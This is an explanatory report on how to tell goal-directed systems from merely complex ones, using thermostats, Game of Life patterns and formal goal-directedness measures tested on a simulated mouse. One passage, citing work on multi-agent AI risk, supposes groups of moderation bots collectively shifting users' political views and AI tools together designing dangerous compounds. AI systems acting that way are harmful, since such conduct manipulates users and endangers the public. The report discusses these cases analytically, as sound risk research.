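# Emergent agency and emergent complexity: why goal-directed systems are hard to recognise and predict

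## What separates a complicated system from one that pursues goals

Emergence occurs when a whole with many interacting parts has a property or behaviour that none of the parts shows alone. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards. Often the result is emergent complexity, which is intricate structure or dynamics with no outcome that the system works to reach. Sometimes it is emergent agency, in which the whole pursues a goal that none of its parts need have. The two can look much the same to someone who only watches, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to interfere with the system.

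A snowflake begins as a speck of ice in a cloud. Water molecules from the surrounding vapour freeze onto it in a hexagonal lattice, so the crystal grows six sides. Its corners stick out into moister air, so they collect vapour faster than the flat faces and lengthen into arms, which sprout side branches for the same reason. No molecule contains a plan of the star. If the air warms by a few degrees, the crystal keeps growing in a different form, perhaps as a plate or a needle. If an arm snaps off, the other five keep lengthening at whatever rate the air allows, and nothing slows them so that the sixth can catch up. The final shape results from the temperatures and humidities that the crystal fell through.

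A heated room with a thermostat is far less intricate than a snowflake, but only the room has a goal. A sensor measures the air temperature, and a switch compares the reading with a set value, say 20 degrees, turning the heating on below 19.5 and off above 20.5. If someone opens a window in January, the temperature drops, the heating runs for longer than usual, and the room warms back towards 20, provided the heater is strong enough. A room that starts at 12 degrees also ends up at 20. Levin and Resnik (2026) put the lower boundary in about the same place in *Mind Everywhere*, a biologist's and a bioethicist's proposal for testing claims about goals. A thermostat meets their minimum for having a goal, unlike a chunk of granite or a diamond.

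A complicated system, such as a watch, has many parts that each do a fixed job, so an engineer can understand it by studying them one at a time. In a complex system, the parts affect one another so strongly that studying them separately misses much of what happens. Neither term implies a goal. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) takes that term from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. In this sense, a goal is a target state that a system tends to reach from different starting points and despite disturbances, and nobody needs to have it in mind. Goal-directedness is the degree to which that tendency explains what the system does, and researchers have tried to measure it.

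The states that a system can move through make up its problem space. For the heated room, this is a single scale of temperatures. It can also be the positions on a map, the shapes a body could take, the prices a seller could charge or the orderings of a list. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation, and the thermostat's policy can be stated in one sentence. Zhang and colleagues remark that people are good at spotting goals in medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds through ordinary space, and much worse at it elsewhere. For example, a group of cells that corrects the shape of an organ is moving through a space of possible shapes, which nobody can see.

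### The signs of a goal

The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that all goal-directed things share two features, persistence and plasticity. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, define both in terms of a trajectory. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after being knocked off it, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from a variety of starting points. Their main example is the dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand.

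The beetle also shows the use of a perturbation test, an experiment that blocks, displaces or damages a system to see whether it still reaches the same outcome, perhaps by another route. Stones do not stop the beetle from getting away from the pile, but Babcock and McShea report that beetles fail to get away when a small shield over the head blocks their view of the sky, because they steer by polarised light. The beetle's success despite the stones is evidence of a goal, and its failure under the shield shows that pursuing the goal depends on seeing the sky.

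Writers also use "plasticity" to mean having many routes to one outcome. This sense goes back to the psychologist William James, who defined intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, illustrate it with a bar magnet that moves towards its counterpart. An obstacle in the direct path stops the magnet for good, whereas an intelligent system surveys its surroundings for another way. Levin and Resnik keep the two ideas apart and call having several means "diversity", as when an animal cools itself by panting or by sitting in the shade. The distinction matters for simple machines. The heated room reaches 20 degrees from many starting points, but it has only one way to warm itself, so if the gas fails, the temperature falls.

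Delayed gratification, which means moving temporarily further from a goal in order to reach it later, is a more demanding sign. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, describes a landscape whose height represents unresolved strain among the parts of a system. An ordinary physical system rolls downhill and stops in the nearest hollow, even if a much deeper one lies behind the next ridge. To reach the deeper hollow, it would first have to climb, which would temporarily increase the strain. Watson equates goal-directed behaviour in a system of this kind with taking such a detour. Zhang and colleagues report these detours even in short programs that sort lists of numbers.

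The landscape also shows a problem with the two milder signs, persistence and plasticity. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push and gets there from anywhere on the rim, so it is goal-directed if the two signs are read literally. Babcock and McShea accept this kind of result and count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed. Most people will find that too generous, which is a reason to look for a detour as well. Detours can also mislead, since marbles in a shaken tray sometimes move uphill. A detour is good evidence when an obstacle causes it and the system would have gone straight without the obstacle.

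### The intentional stance

Once a system passes tests like these, an observer can often predict it without knowing how it works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance", which means treating the system as having beliefs and goals and asking what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, summarise how he distinguished it from two other stances. An observer taking the physical stance predicts a system from the microphysical facts about it, and one taking the design stance predicts it from the functions of its parts. Dennett held that successful predictions are enough to justify the intentional stance, whether or not the system has some further inner purpose.

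Assuming that a system has goals can make its behaviour easier to predict. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow the currents in its processor, and few players have read its code. But a player who assumes that the program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can predict with fair confidence that it will take an undefended queen.

Ignoring the mechanism makes a prediction little worse when the system corrects errors. To predict a room's temperature from how its heating works, we would have to trace the effect of every disturbance, including open windows, guests and the weather. If we know the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, we can leave most of these out because the system cancels their effects. The forecast "about 20 degrees" holds for a gas boiler, a heat pump and an electric radiator alike. Nothing cancels the differences between one snowflake's fall through the cloud and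 another's, so predicting a snowflake's shape requires those details.

The method predicts where a system will end up, but not much about the path or the timing. It also fails when a disturbance affects the mechanism that makes the corrections. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, which makes no sense to an observer who knows only that the system "wants" 20 degrees. That observer has to return to the design stance to find out that the circuit regulates the temperature at the sensor, which is usually but not always the temperature of the room. Bourrat and Barron argue that in biology, explanations from goals are shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses, but they can also leave out critical details and lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion.

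An older complaint is that the stance can be applied too easily. One could say that a stone wants to be at the centre of the Earth and correctly predict that it will fall. But the talk of wanting adds nothing, since the law of gravity predicts the fall just as briefly and predicts its speed better. The stance is worth adopting where it works better than the simpler description, which has to be tested by experiment. Levin and Resnik likewise argue that goal talk should be neither ruled out nor granted for any system without experimental support. They warn against both seeing minds everywhere and habitually choosing whichever adequate explanation assumes the least mental ability, a rule biologists call Morgan's Canon.

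A complete mechanical account of a system does not rule out its having goals. Watson assumes that every system he discusses has such an account, at least in principle, and still asks about its agency. Levin and Resnik add that a discovery can always be explained in terms of chemistry afterwards, but that this is different from having used chemistry to make it. They compare someone who insists on chemical explanations to someone who denies that algorithms exist and uses only the equations of electromagnetism to understand a computer. The comparison shows that a higher-level description can be the useful one, but it leaves open whether the useful description of a given tissue or colony includes goals.

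### Where the contrast comes from

The distinction between emergent complexity and emergent goal-directedness comes largely from Michael Levin's group at Tufts University, which studies how cells build bodies. Zhang and colleagues grant that scientists have learned a great deal about how complexity arises from simple local rules, but object that most of this work concerns cases like fractals, static figures whose pattern repeats at every scale. They argue that there are also "second-order behaviors" from which goals, preferences and memory originate. They distinguish open-loop emergence, where a system follows its rules to whatever result they produce, as with a snowflake, from closed-loop control, where the system acts to reduce the distance between its present state and a target. McMillen and Levin make the same distinction between mere emergent complexity and systems that solve problems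 in new circumstances.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists a related idea, "emergent agency", among seven factors that could make groups of AI agents dangerous. It excludes cases where the whole only does more of what each part already does. It also excludes another common sense of "emergent" in AI, which refers to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. It divides the remaining cases into two kinds. The first is emergent capabilities, which are things a group can do that no member can do alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, which no single termite can do. Similarly, separate programs for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together design dangerous compounds, a task far beyond any one of them.

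An emergent goal is an objective that predicts what a group does but does not fit its individual members. Following Dennett, Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal only where doing so helps predict behaviour. They imagine moderation bots on a social network that each try to raise engagement or filter unwanted content, but as a group steadily shift users' political views. The example is weaker than it looks, because a steady shift could be a side effect, like the backward movement of a traffic jam. The evidence for a goal would be much stronger if some outside event pushed opinion back and the bots then restored the shift by other means. Hammond and colleagues call the whole discussion speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

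Their division is useful because a system can have capabilities without goals, or goals without the capabilities to achieve them. The chemistry programs could be dangerous without pursuing anything if a person with bad intentions gave them instructions. A group could also pursue a goal but be too weak to reach it.

### Rival definitions of agency

The literature disagrees more about what makes something an agent than about goals. Levin and Resnik give the most permissive definition, that an agent is a system that can promote its goals. It need not be conscious or alive, so corporations and computer programs can qualify. They list more than twenty characteristics, ranging from persistence and plasticity through learning and planning to moral judgement, but decline to give necessary and sufficient conditions. The more of these characteristics a system has, the more intelligent they consider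 it. An observer has to detect the characteristics from outside, by perturbing the system. Levin and Resnik concede that this detection is fallible and depends on the observer, since one with the wrong tools will miss an agent that another would find.

Babcock and McShea want a definition of agency that does not depend on the observer, so they define it as control from within. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out, and the other swims out to escape noisy children. Both movements have a direction, but only the second swimmer's own parts steer the movement, so only that swimmer acts as an agent. The more layers of control a thing has inside it, the more agency it can have. A rock has almost none, a bacterium has some, and a hurricane has a little too, because its large rotating mass directs the eye and the eye wall within it.

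A stricter tradition ties agency to life. Babcock and McShea cite Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues for it, along with the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. On this view, an agent must be a distinct individual that keeps itself in existence, is the source of its own actions, and acts by a norm of its own. The norm comes from the individual's precarious condition. A cell falls apart if it fails to take in food, so food is good for it in a way that 20 degrees is not good for a thermostat. Bourrat and Barron use a related but cruder test to decide which living things are candidates for having goals. They imagine taking the thing out of its place and setting it down at random in its normal environment. It is a candidate if it can keep itself going there and reproduce. Genes and most organs fail this test, while many cells, most organisms and whole honeybee colonies pass.

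These definitions can rank the same creature in opposite ways. A bacterium in a food gradient runs and tumbles towards the food, but without a gradient it runs and tumbles aimlessly. On Babcock and McShea's reading, Moreno and Mossio would probably not call the aimless movement agency, because it does nothing for the cell's survival. Babcock and McShea themselves say that the aimless bacterium has more agency than the feeding one, because no outside field is directing it, and they accept that it starves. The choice of definition matters even more for software. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) compares living systems with algorithmic ones and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so.

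A definition of agency based on what a system is made of is little help in comparing cellular automata, embryos, markets and groups of AI agents. In this report, agency therefore means goal-directed behaviour, which comes in degrees and which an observer establishes by perturbing the system. Agency is emergent when the goal belongs to the whole system and need not belong to any of its parts. This is close to Levin and Resnik's position, but it also draws on Watson, who asks whether the whole has more agency than its parts rather than whether it meets an absolute threshold. A collective agent is then a group whose behaviour an observer predicts better from a goal of the group than from the separate goals of its members.

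The drawback is that this definition of agency is minimal enough to count a thermostat as an agent. It also does not cover consciousness or moral status. McMillen and Levin make no claim about the first-person experience of the collectives they describe, and Levin and Resnik say that they have no clear view of how or why experience arises. Levin and Resnik think that unfamiliar kinds of mind will force sharper questions about what people owe to the agents they create, but blocking a system's path and watching it find another does not answer those questions.

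## Conway's Game of Life: complexity without a goal

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under one fixed rule. The mathematician John Conway devised it, and Gardner (1970) described it to a wide readership in *The Game of Life, Part I*. A person only chooses which cells are alive at the start, and the rule determines every step after that.

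Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A dead cell comes alive at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. A living cell stays alive if it has two or three living neighbours, and otherwise it dies. These are the only rules, and none of them specifies an outcome that a pattern should reach.

### Two patterns by hand

Three living cells in a horizontal row become a vertical column after one step. The two end cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The dead cells directly above and below it each touch all three living cells, so they come alive. At the second step, the same rules turn the column back into a row. Players call this pattern a blinker, and it alternates between row and column for ever.

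The glider has five living cells. Here it is over four steps, with O for a living cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. O . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . O .   O . O .   . . O .   . O . .   . . O .
O O O .   . O O .   O . O .   . . O O   . . . O
. . . .   . O . .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left end of the bottom row die because each has only one living neighbour. The other three survive. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours and come alive, one just above the left end of the bottom row and one just below its middle. The dead cell in the centre has five and stays dead. Each later step also removes two cells and adds two. After the fourth step, the original shape reappears one cell further down and one to the right. The pattern travels even though the cells stay in place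 and only switch on and off. Richard Guy discovered the pattern in 1969, according to the *Glider* page of ConwayLife's hobbyist encyclopedia.

### Patterns with no shortcut

Once we know the glider's cycle, we can work out where it will be without simulating every step. After 1,000 steps in an otherwise empty grid, it will be 250 cells down and 250 to the right. The R pentomino, which also starts with five living cells, has no such shortcut. It spreads irregularly, throwing off gliders and scattering debris, and there is no obvious way to tell from its starting shape whether it will grow for ever. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, reports that people ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps within a region of 51 by 109 cells.

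Bedau, a philosopher, uses this case to define weak emergence. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rule and the outside conditions, including the starting position, but can be derived from them only by simulation. The R pentomino's limited growth is weakly emergent, as far as anyone knows, but the glider's position after 1,000 steps is not. For Bedau, even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to run the simulation, though it would finish sooner, so the need to simulate doesn't come from people being too slow or ignorant to find a shortcut.

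Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding its result takes substantially less work than going through the process itself. Bedau's idea overlaps heavily with this one, but it applies to a property of the whole rather than to the computation that leads there. Proving that no shortcut exists is much harder than failing to find one, so the claim that a particular pattern has none usually remains a well-supported guess.

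Statistical predictions can still succeed where individual ones fail. Bedau notes that nobody can generally tell by inspection whether a given random arrangement will soon produce a glider, but that someone who runs many of them learns that most do. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later revision of his account, objects that his definition counts large-scale randomness as emergent, since patternless noise also has to be simulated. The revision adds the requirement that the large-scale behaviour can be described in a compressed form.

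Conway invented the Game of Life and knew its complete rule, but he wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit. Gardner pointed out that a "gun", a pattern that keeps firing moving objects, would disprove this, and players later found guns that fire a stream of gliders.

Guns also allow people to build computers inside the grid. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0. People can arrange guns and "eaters", which destroy gliders, into the logic gates that make up any digital circuit. Conway proved that these gates suffice for a universal computer, which can run any program given enough space and time. Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*, treats the long effort to build parts such as guns and logic gates as a case study in how innovation proceeds.

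No general method, however slow, can decide for every starting pattern whether it ever settles down. We can build a computer in Life that becomes still if its program finishes and keeps changing otherwise, so a method that worked for every pattern could also decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve this problem, known as the halting problem.

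The proof rules out a general method for predicting the fate of every pattern on an unlimited grid, but the fate of many particular patterns is easy to work out. We can always find a pattern's state after a given number of steps by running the rule that far, but we can't always know whether a pattern that is still changing after a billion steps will ever stop. A pattern can be unpredictable in this way without having a goal.

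### Disturbing a glider

Someone who only watched a glider might say that it was trying to get to the corner of the grid. That would even predict its path. The perturbation test gives a different impression. Removing one of the five living cells from the starting position above has these effects:

| Cell removed | What follows |
|---|---|
| Top cell | A motionless six-cell ring after 3 steps |
| Cell in the middle row | Four blinkers after 11 steps |
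| Left end of the bottom row | A motionless two-by-two block after 2 steps |
| Middle of the bottom row | An empty grid after 2 steps |
| Right end of the bottom row | An empty grid after 3 steps |

None of these is a glider, and none moves towards the corner. Adding a cell can be just as destructive. If we fill in the dead cell at the centre of the starting position, the grid is empty after four steps.

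In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer tested a glider in every possible arrangement of the cells immediately around it. He counts the glider as its five living cells plus the 17 dead cells that touch them, because the glider can't continue unless those are dead. The 24 cells around this patch can each be alive or dead, which gives 16,777,216 possible surroundings. A glider alternates between two forms, not counting rotations and reflections, and Beer tested both. At the next step, 99.57% of the surroundings destroyed the glider in one form and 99.87% destroyed it in the other.

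These percentages make the glider look somewhat more fragile than it is in practice, because they weight every arrangement equally. The average arrangement has 12 living cells next to the glider, whereas a settled grid is mostly empty. The hardier form survives 72,440 arrangements. In 8,320 of these, it carries on as if nothing were there, and in 43,008 it reverses direction. A reversed glider keeps travelling in the new direction as steadily as it did in the old one, so it lacks persistence. Beer also found that any change to the normal cycle requires at least two separate groups of living cells nearby. A single stray cell in the surrounding ring therefore either leaves the glider's next step unchanged or destroys it.

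Beer himself is interested in whether the glider is an individual. He draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing the components it depends on. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A glider's arrangement of cells determines which cells live and die next, and these changes recreate the arrangement. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* therefore uses gliders as a toy model of "minimal persistent individuals". On this view, surroundings are good for the glider if it continues in them and bad if it falls apart.

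The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that self-production only distinguishes surviving from not surviving. For something like better and worse, a system must also regulate itself in relation to the limits of its own survival. Beer replies that different encounters leave a surviving glider in different states, which affect what it can survive next, so its ordinary dynamics already make its responses depend on its past. That is true, but a different response is not necessarily a correction. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) shows that whether a glider is about to perish depends partly on cells two rings out, which it cannot sense. This finding fits Di Paolo's objection better.

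The glider can cease to exist, so it has something at stake under definitions of agency based on life, but it does nothing to avoid destruction. This makes it almost the reverse of the thermostat, which corrects errors but has nothing at stake if it fails.

### A pattern that recovers

The eater is a harder case. The common one has seven living cells and stays unchanged when left alone:

```
O O . .
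O . O .
. . O .
. . O O
```

A glider approaches diagonally from the upper left, heading for the eater's top-left corner. In the first step of the collision, two new cells form a bridge between them. In the second, overcrowding kills the bridge, two of the glider's five cells and the eater's corner cell, while a third glider cell dies of isolation. The corner cell is alive again after the third step. By the fourth, nothing remains of the glider and the eater has regained its original shape, so it can destroy the next glider in the same way.

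This looks like self-repair, and on a literal reading it satisfies the definition of a goal, because the eater returns to a particular state after a disturbance. But if we delete the same corner cell with no glider present, the eater does not grow it back. The rest of the pattern breaks down, and the grid is empty after six steps.

The difference comes from one new living cell, which the dying bridge leaves beside the gap during the collision. Together with two cells of the eater, it gives the empty corner the three living neighbours it needs to come alive. The collision with the glider happens to supply the third neighbour, and nothing in the eater responds to the loss of the corner as such.

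Recovery from one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence of a goal. Failing some tests doesn't rule out a goal either, since a thermostat also fails if someone puts a lamp beside its sensor. A better test is whether the supposed goal predicts what happens under disturbances that we didn't use to infer it. A thermostat's set temperature passes this test, but "the eater returns to its shape" fails when we switch off only the cell that the eater had just replaced, so a list of the collisions it survives describes it better than a goal does.

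An observer's decisions also affect the result. Beer and colleagues count a pattern as destroyed if its organisation is disrupted at all, but they acknowledge that someone could count it as surviving if it re-formed immediately. By the strict definition, an eater is destroyed each time it consumes another pattern, and a new eater replaces it. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* proposes definitions of robustness to disturbance and retargetability that could make such comparisons less dependent on impressions. Retargetability is roughly how easily a change to the system would make it reach a different outcome. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature, but the eater has no similar control.

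### Could a small pattern steer a large grid?

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) poses a much more ambitious problem than designing an eater. We can choose the starting state of one corner that covers less than a trillionth of an enormous grid. All the other cells start at random, and we can't see them. Could we design the corner so that, after a long time, the whole grid resembles a giant smiley face?

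Flint asks for a pattern that succeeds in at least 99% of random surroundings, because no pattern can succeed in all of them. If the far corner contained the same pattern rotated by half a turn, and the rest of the grid were empty, every later state would keep that symmetry, which a smiley face lacks. He also asks only for a close resemblance to a smiley face, because some arrangements of cells can never arise from an earlier one. This makes the question a huge perturbation test that requires the same outcome from almost every starting point.

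Rival designs should not be a serious problem. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Flint's post, estimated how large a specific pattern could be and still turn up by chance. A pattern of *n* cells appears at any given place with probability 1/2ⁿ, so we would expect a copy in a random area of *A* cells only if *n* is less than log₂ *A*. Even with 10¹²⁰ cells, the limit is a square of about 20 by 20, which is almost certainly too small to do anything clever.

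The obstacle is "ash", the scatter of small still or blinking patterns that players expect a large random region to settle into quickly. A builder would have to clear this away without making more. Cunningham fired gliders at ash along 20 neighbouring lanes, hoping to cut a path through it, but got a "stalagmite of ash". Another commenter recognised the description from trying the same thing with glider guns. In 2021 nobody knew how to clear the ash or how to prove that it was impossible. Dave Greene later reported experiments from October of that year that made a clearing mechanism look much more likely, though still unproven.

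Flint suspects that any pattern able to do the job would have to perceive, think and act in a way we would recognise as AI. A commenter, itaibn0, disagrees, arguing that ash is much the same everywhere, so if any procedure clears it, a designer could work out that procedure in advance and build it into the corner. The pattern would then repeat the procedure without much intelligence of its own. This seems right about ash, but it does not settle whether the pattern would have a goal. A machine that turned almost any random grid into the same picture would have a goal in the minimal sense used here, whether it reasoned or followed a fixed routine.

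Life can contain goal-directed systems. Because the grid can run any program, it can simulate a heated room with a thermostat. If we lower the simulated temperature, the program brings it back up, although a stray glider could wreck the pattern of cells that runs it. The program's goal comes from how somebody arranged the cells at the start, not from the rule for living and dying cells, which is the same rule that drives the R-pentomino.

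## A simulated mouse and four tests for a goal

A simulated mouse stands at the junction between the two arms of a maze. Before each run, a coin toss decides which arm gets the cheese, and the smell is stronger on that side. The mouse turns left or right and walks to the end of the arm. It reaches the cheese in nine of ten runs. The mouse seems to have a goal, and researchers have proposed several formal tests for whether a system has one. The maze is small enough for us to work through four of these tests by hand.

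### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, an essay from 2020, Flint defines an "optimizing system" by two sets of states. The basin of attraction contains the states that the system can start from, and the target set is a much smaller set inside it. A system qualifies if it tends to move from anywhere in the basin to the target set, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way. In symbols, for a basin *B* and a target set *T*:

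if x₀ is in *B*, then xₜ is in *T* once *t* is large enough

Here xₜ is the state at time *t*. A disturbance that leaves the system inside *B* only gives it a new starting point, so the formula covers these disturbances too.

To apply this test, we have to let the mouse walk square by square and turn round at any point. Suppose each arm has three squares, with the cheese on the last square of one arm. The mouse can be on any of seven squares, counting the junction, and the cheese can be in either of two places, which makes 14 arrangements. In two of them, the mouse is already at the cheese. The ten runs are little help here because they all began at the junction. We have to start the mouse at the far end of the wrong arm, or move the cheese while the mouse is walking. The mouse passes if it reaches the cheese from all 14 arrangements, and fails if it stays in the empty arm after a wrong turn.

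One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. A satellite fails the test because a push puts it into a different orbit and it doesn't return to the original one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it fails too, because a drop outside has no tendency to return.

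Many things pass this test. If we replace the mouse with a marble and balance the maze like a seesaw, so that the weight of the cheese tips the floor towards it, the marble rolls to the cheese from every square. It rolls back if we move the cheese to the other arm. Flint accepts cases like this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system because a barrier on the slope stops it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's code could disable the robot or reverse its goal.

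The definition doesn't specify how small the target set must be. The target makes up one-seventh of the arrangements when each arm has three squares, but one sixty-first when each has thirty, although the mouse behaves no differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the definition also doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint thinks this question often has no answer, and compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. That view is reasonable if we only want to predict where the cheese hunt will end, but to predict what the mouse will do in another maze, we need to separate it from this one.

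### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a comparison between two kinds of description. A "device" description states directly which output follows which input. An "agent" description states a goal and works out the outputs from it. Bayes' rule then says how far the observed behaviour should shift our opinion:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour if agent) / P(behaviour if device)

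In the simplest version, the only alternative to a cheese-seeking mouse is one that turns at random. Suppose the seeker errs 10% of the time. It produces a given sequence of nine correct turns and one mistake with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Random turning produces the same sequence with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so the sequence is about 40 times as likely to come from a seeker. If we started with odds of 10 to 1 against the mouse being a seeker, the odds are now about 4 to 1 in favour, or a probability of about 80%.

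This calculation favours the seeker, because we chose its error rate to match the record. Orseau and colleagues instead average over every possible error rate. For nine correct turns out of ten, their formula gives a seeker a probability of 1/110, or about 0.009, of producing the record. The ratio falls from 40 to about 9, and someone who started at 10 to 1 against a seeker ends up at slightly worse than even odds. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, which would make the probability of a seeker 90%.

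In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. The devices were rules that set each move based on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did. The agent description also explained the moves better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The device description was better when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls. A rule for turning at a wall predicts a wall-follower's moves more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

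The method only compares the two descriptions, and both may be bad. For 100 random moves, it gave a 92% probability to "device", though neither description predicted the moves well. The result also depends on the odds the observer assigns beforehand. Orseau and colleagues discuss the option of halving the weight of a device description for every extra bit it takes to write down, but the description's length depends on the language used.

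Kenton and colleagues object that this kind of comparison considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent that wants to stop the water. They add that a goal can hardly shorten the description of a system that, like our mouse, only chooses between two options, because that description is already very short.

### Bits per choice

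*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same mouse to introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. From this we construct a range of imaginary mice. Each one chooses a turn with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it turns at random, and at a very high β it almost never misses. For any given success rate, the formula describes the mouse whose choices are otherwise as random as possible, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and how well it does. We then pick the value of β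 that best predicts the real mouse. With *n* options per choice, the score is:

MEG = the highest average, over all β, of log₂ P(choice given β) − log₂(1/*n*)

For a mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best β is about 1.1, the value at which the predicted success rate is also 90%. The score is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53 bits per choice, on a scale from 0 for a random mouse to 1 bit for a perfect one. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 using natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits.

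This is the same evidence as before in different units. Over ten choices, 0.53 bits per choice adds up to 5.3 bits, and 2^5.3 is about 40, the ratio between the seeker and random turning. But MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness and does not require anyone to state odds beforehand.

Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a mouse whose turns can't affect whether it gets the cheese always scores zero. A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten also scores 0.53, because the utility function predicts its choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could carry a minus sign, but they omit it for simplicity.

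They also tested the measure on a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made its moves more random, the score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, even a perfect player's score fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. Likewise, if both arms of our maze contained cheese, we couldn't conclude that a mouse was seeking cheese from the fact that it always found some.

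### A reflex with the same record

Suppose the mouse has only one rule, to turn towards the stronger smell, and 10% of the time it turns the other way by mistake. We can compare it with a planner that has a map of the maze. The planner uses the smell to work out where the cheese is, predicts where each turn will lead, and picks the turn that leads to the cheese. It also turns the wrong way 10% of the time.

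In the original maze, the two mice behave identically. Our ten runs have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1 for either mouse, so the ratio between them is exactly 1, and more runs of the same kind won't change it. Both mice score 0.53 bits, and both pass Flint's test if the smell can turn them round in the wrong arm. We therefore can't use the ratio of 40, which was evidence against random turning, as evidence of planning.

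Orseau and colleagues would count the smell reflex as a device, so the agent description has a much stronger rival in their full method than in our simplified version. Their formula lets the device have a separate error rate for each smell. If the cheese was on each side five times, the ten runs have a probability of 1/180 under the device description and 1/110 under the agent description. The agent description is ahead by a factor of only 1.6, and that is because it has one error rate instead of two.

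The reflex can still have a goal in the minimal sense used here, since it can reach the cheese from different starting points. The intentional stance can also be useful for a purely reactive system. Orseau and colleagues cite a network inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that can play at a high level without searching through future moves. We need to know whether the mouse will still get the cheese when turning towards the smell no longer works.

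Piping the smell into the empty arm may not distinguish the reflex from the planner. The reflex will follow the smell, and so will the planner, at least at first, if smell is its only clue to where the cheese is. A better experiment keeps the smell accurate and changes the effect of a turn.

### Changing what a turn does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. Their example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips to the opposite side from the one it aimed for. If it aims right, it gets the cheese in 70% of attempts (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, aiming right works only 30% of the time and aiming left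 works 70%. A mouse that was aiming right to get the cheese should then start aiming left, provided it has had a chance to learn about the ice.

We can write π(*m*) for the policy that a system adopts once it has adapted to *m*, a particular way in which its actions lead to outcomes. Roughly, the system is an agent if there is some alternative *m*′ for which

π(*m*) ≠ π(*m*′)

while everything else stays the same. Kenton and colleagues add a check that the policy stops responding when the actions no longer affect anything. This rules out a system whose behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to its consequences.

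For our maze, we can swap the exits. A left turn now puts the mouse in the right arm and a right turn puts it in the left arm, while the smell still comes from the side where the cheese is. (This is easier in a simulation, because in a real maze the smell would probably follow the new corridors.) We then let the mouse explore without any cheese or smell, so that it can learn where the turns lead but never gets a reward. Finally, we save the program's state and start each of ten test runs from that saved copy. Each is then the mouse's first run with cheese in the altered maze. Apart from occasional slips, we would expect these results:

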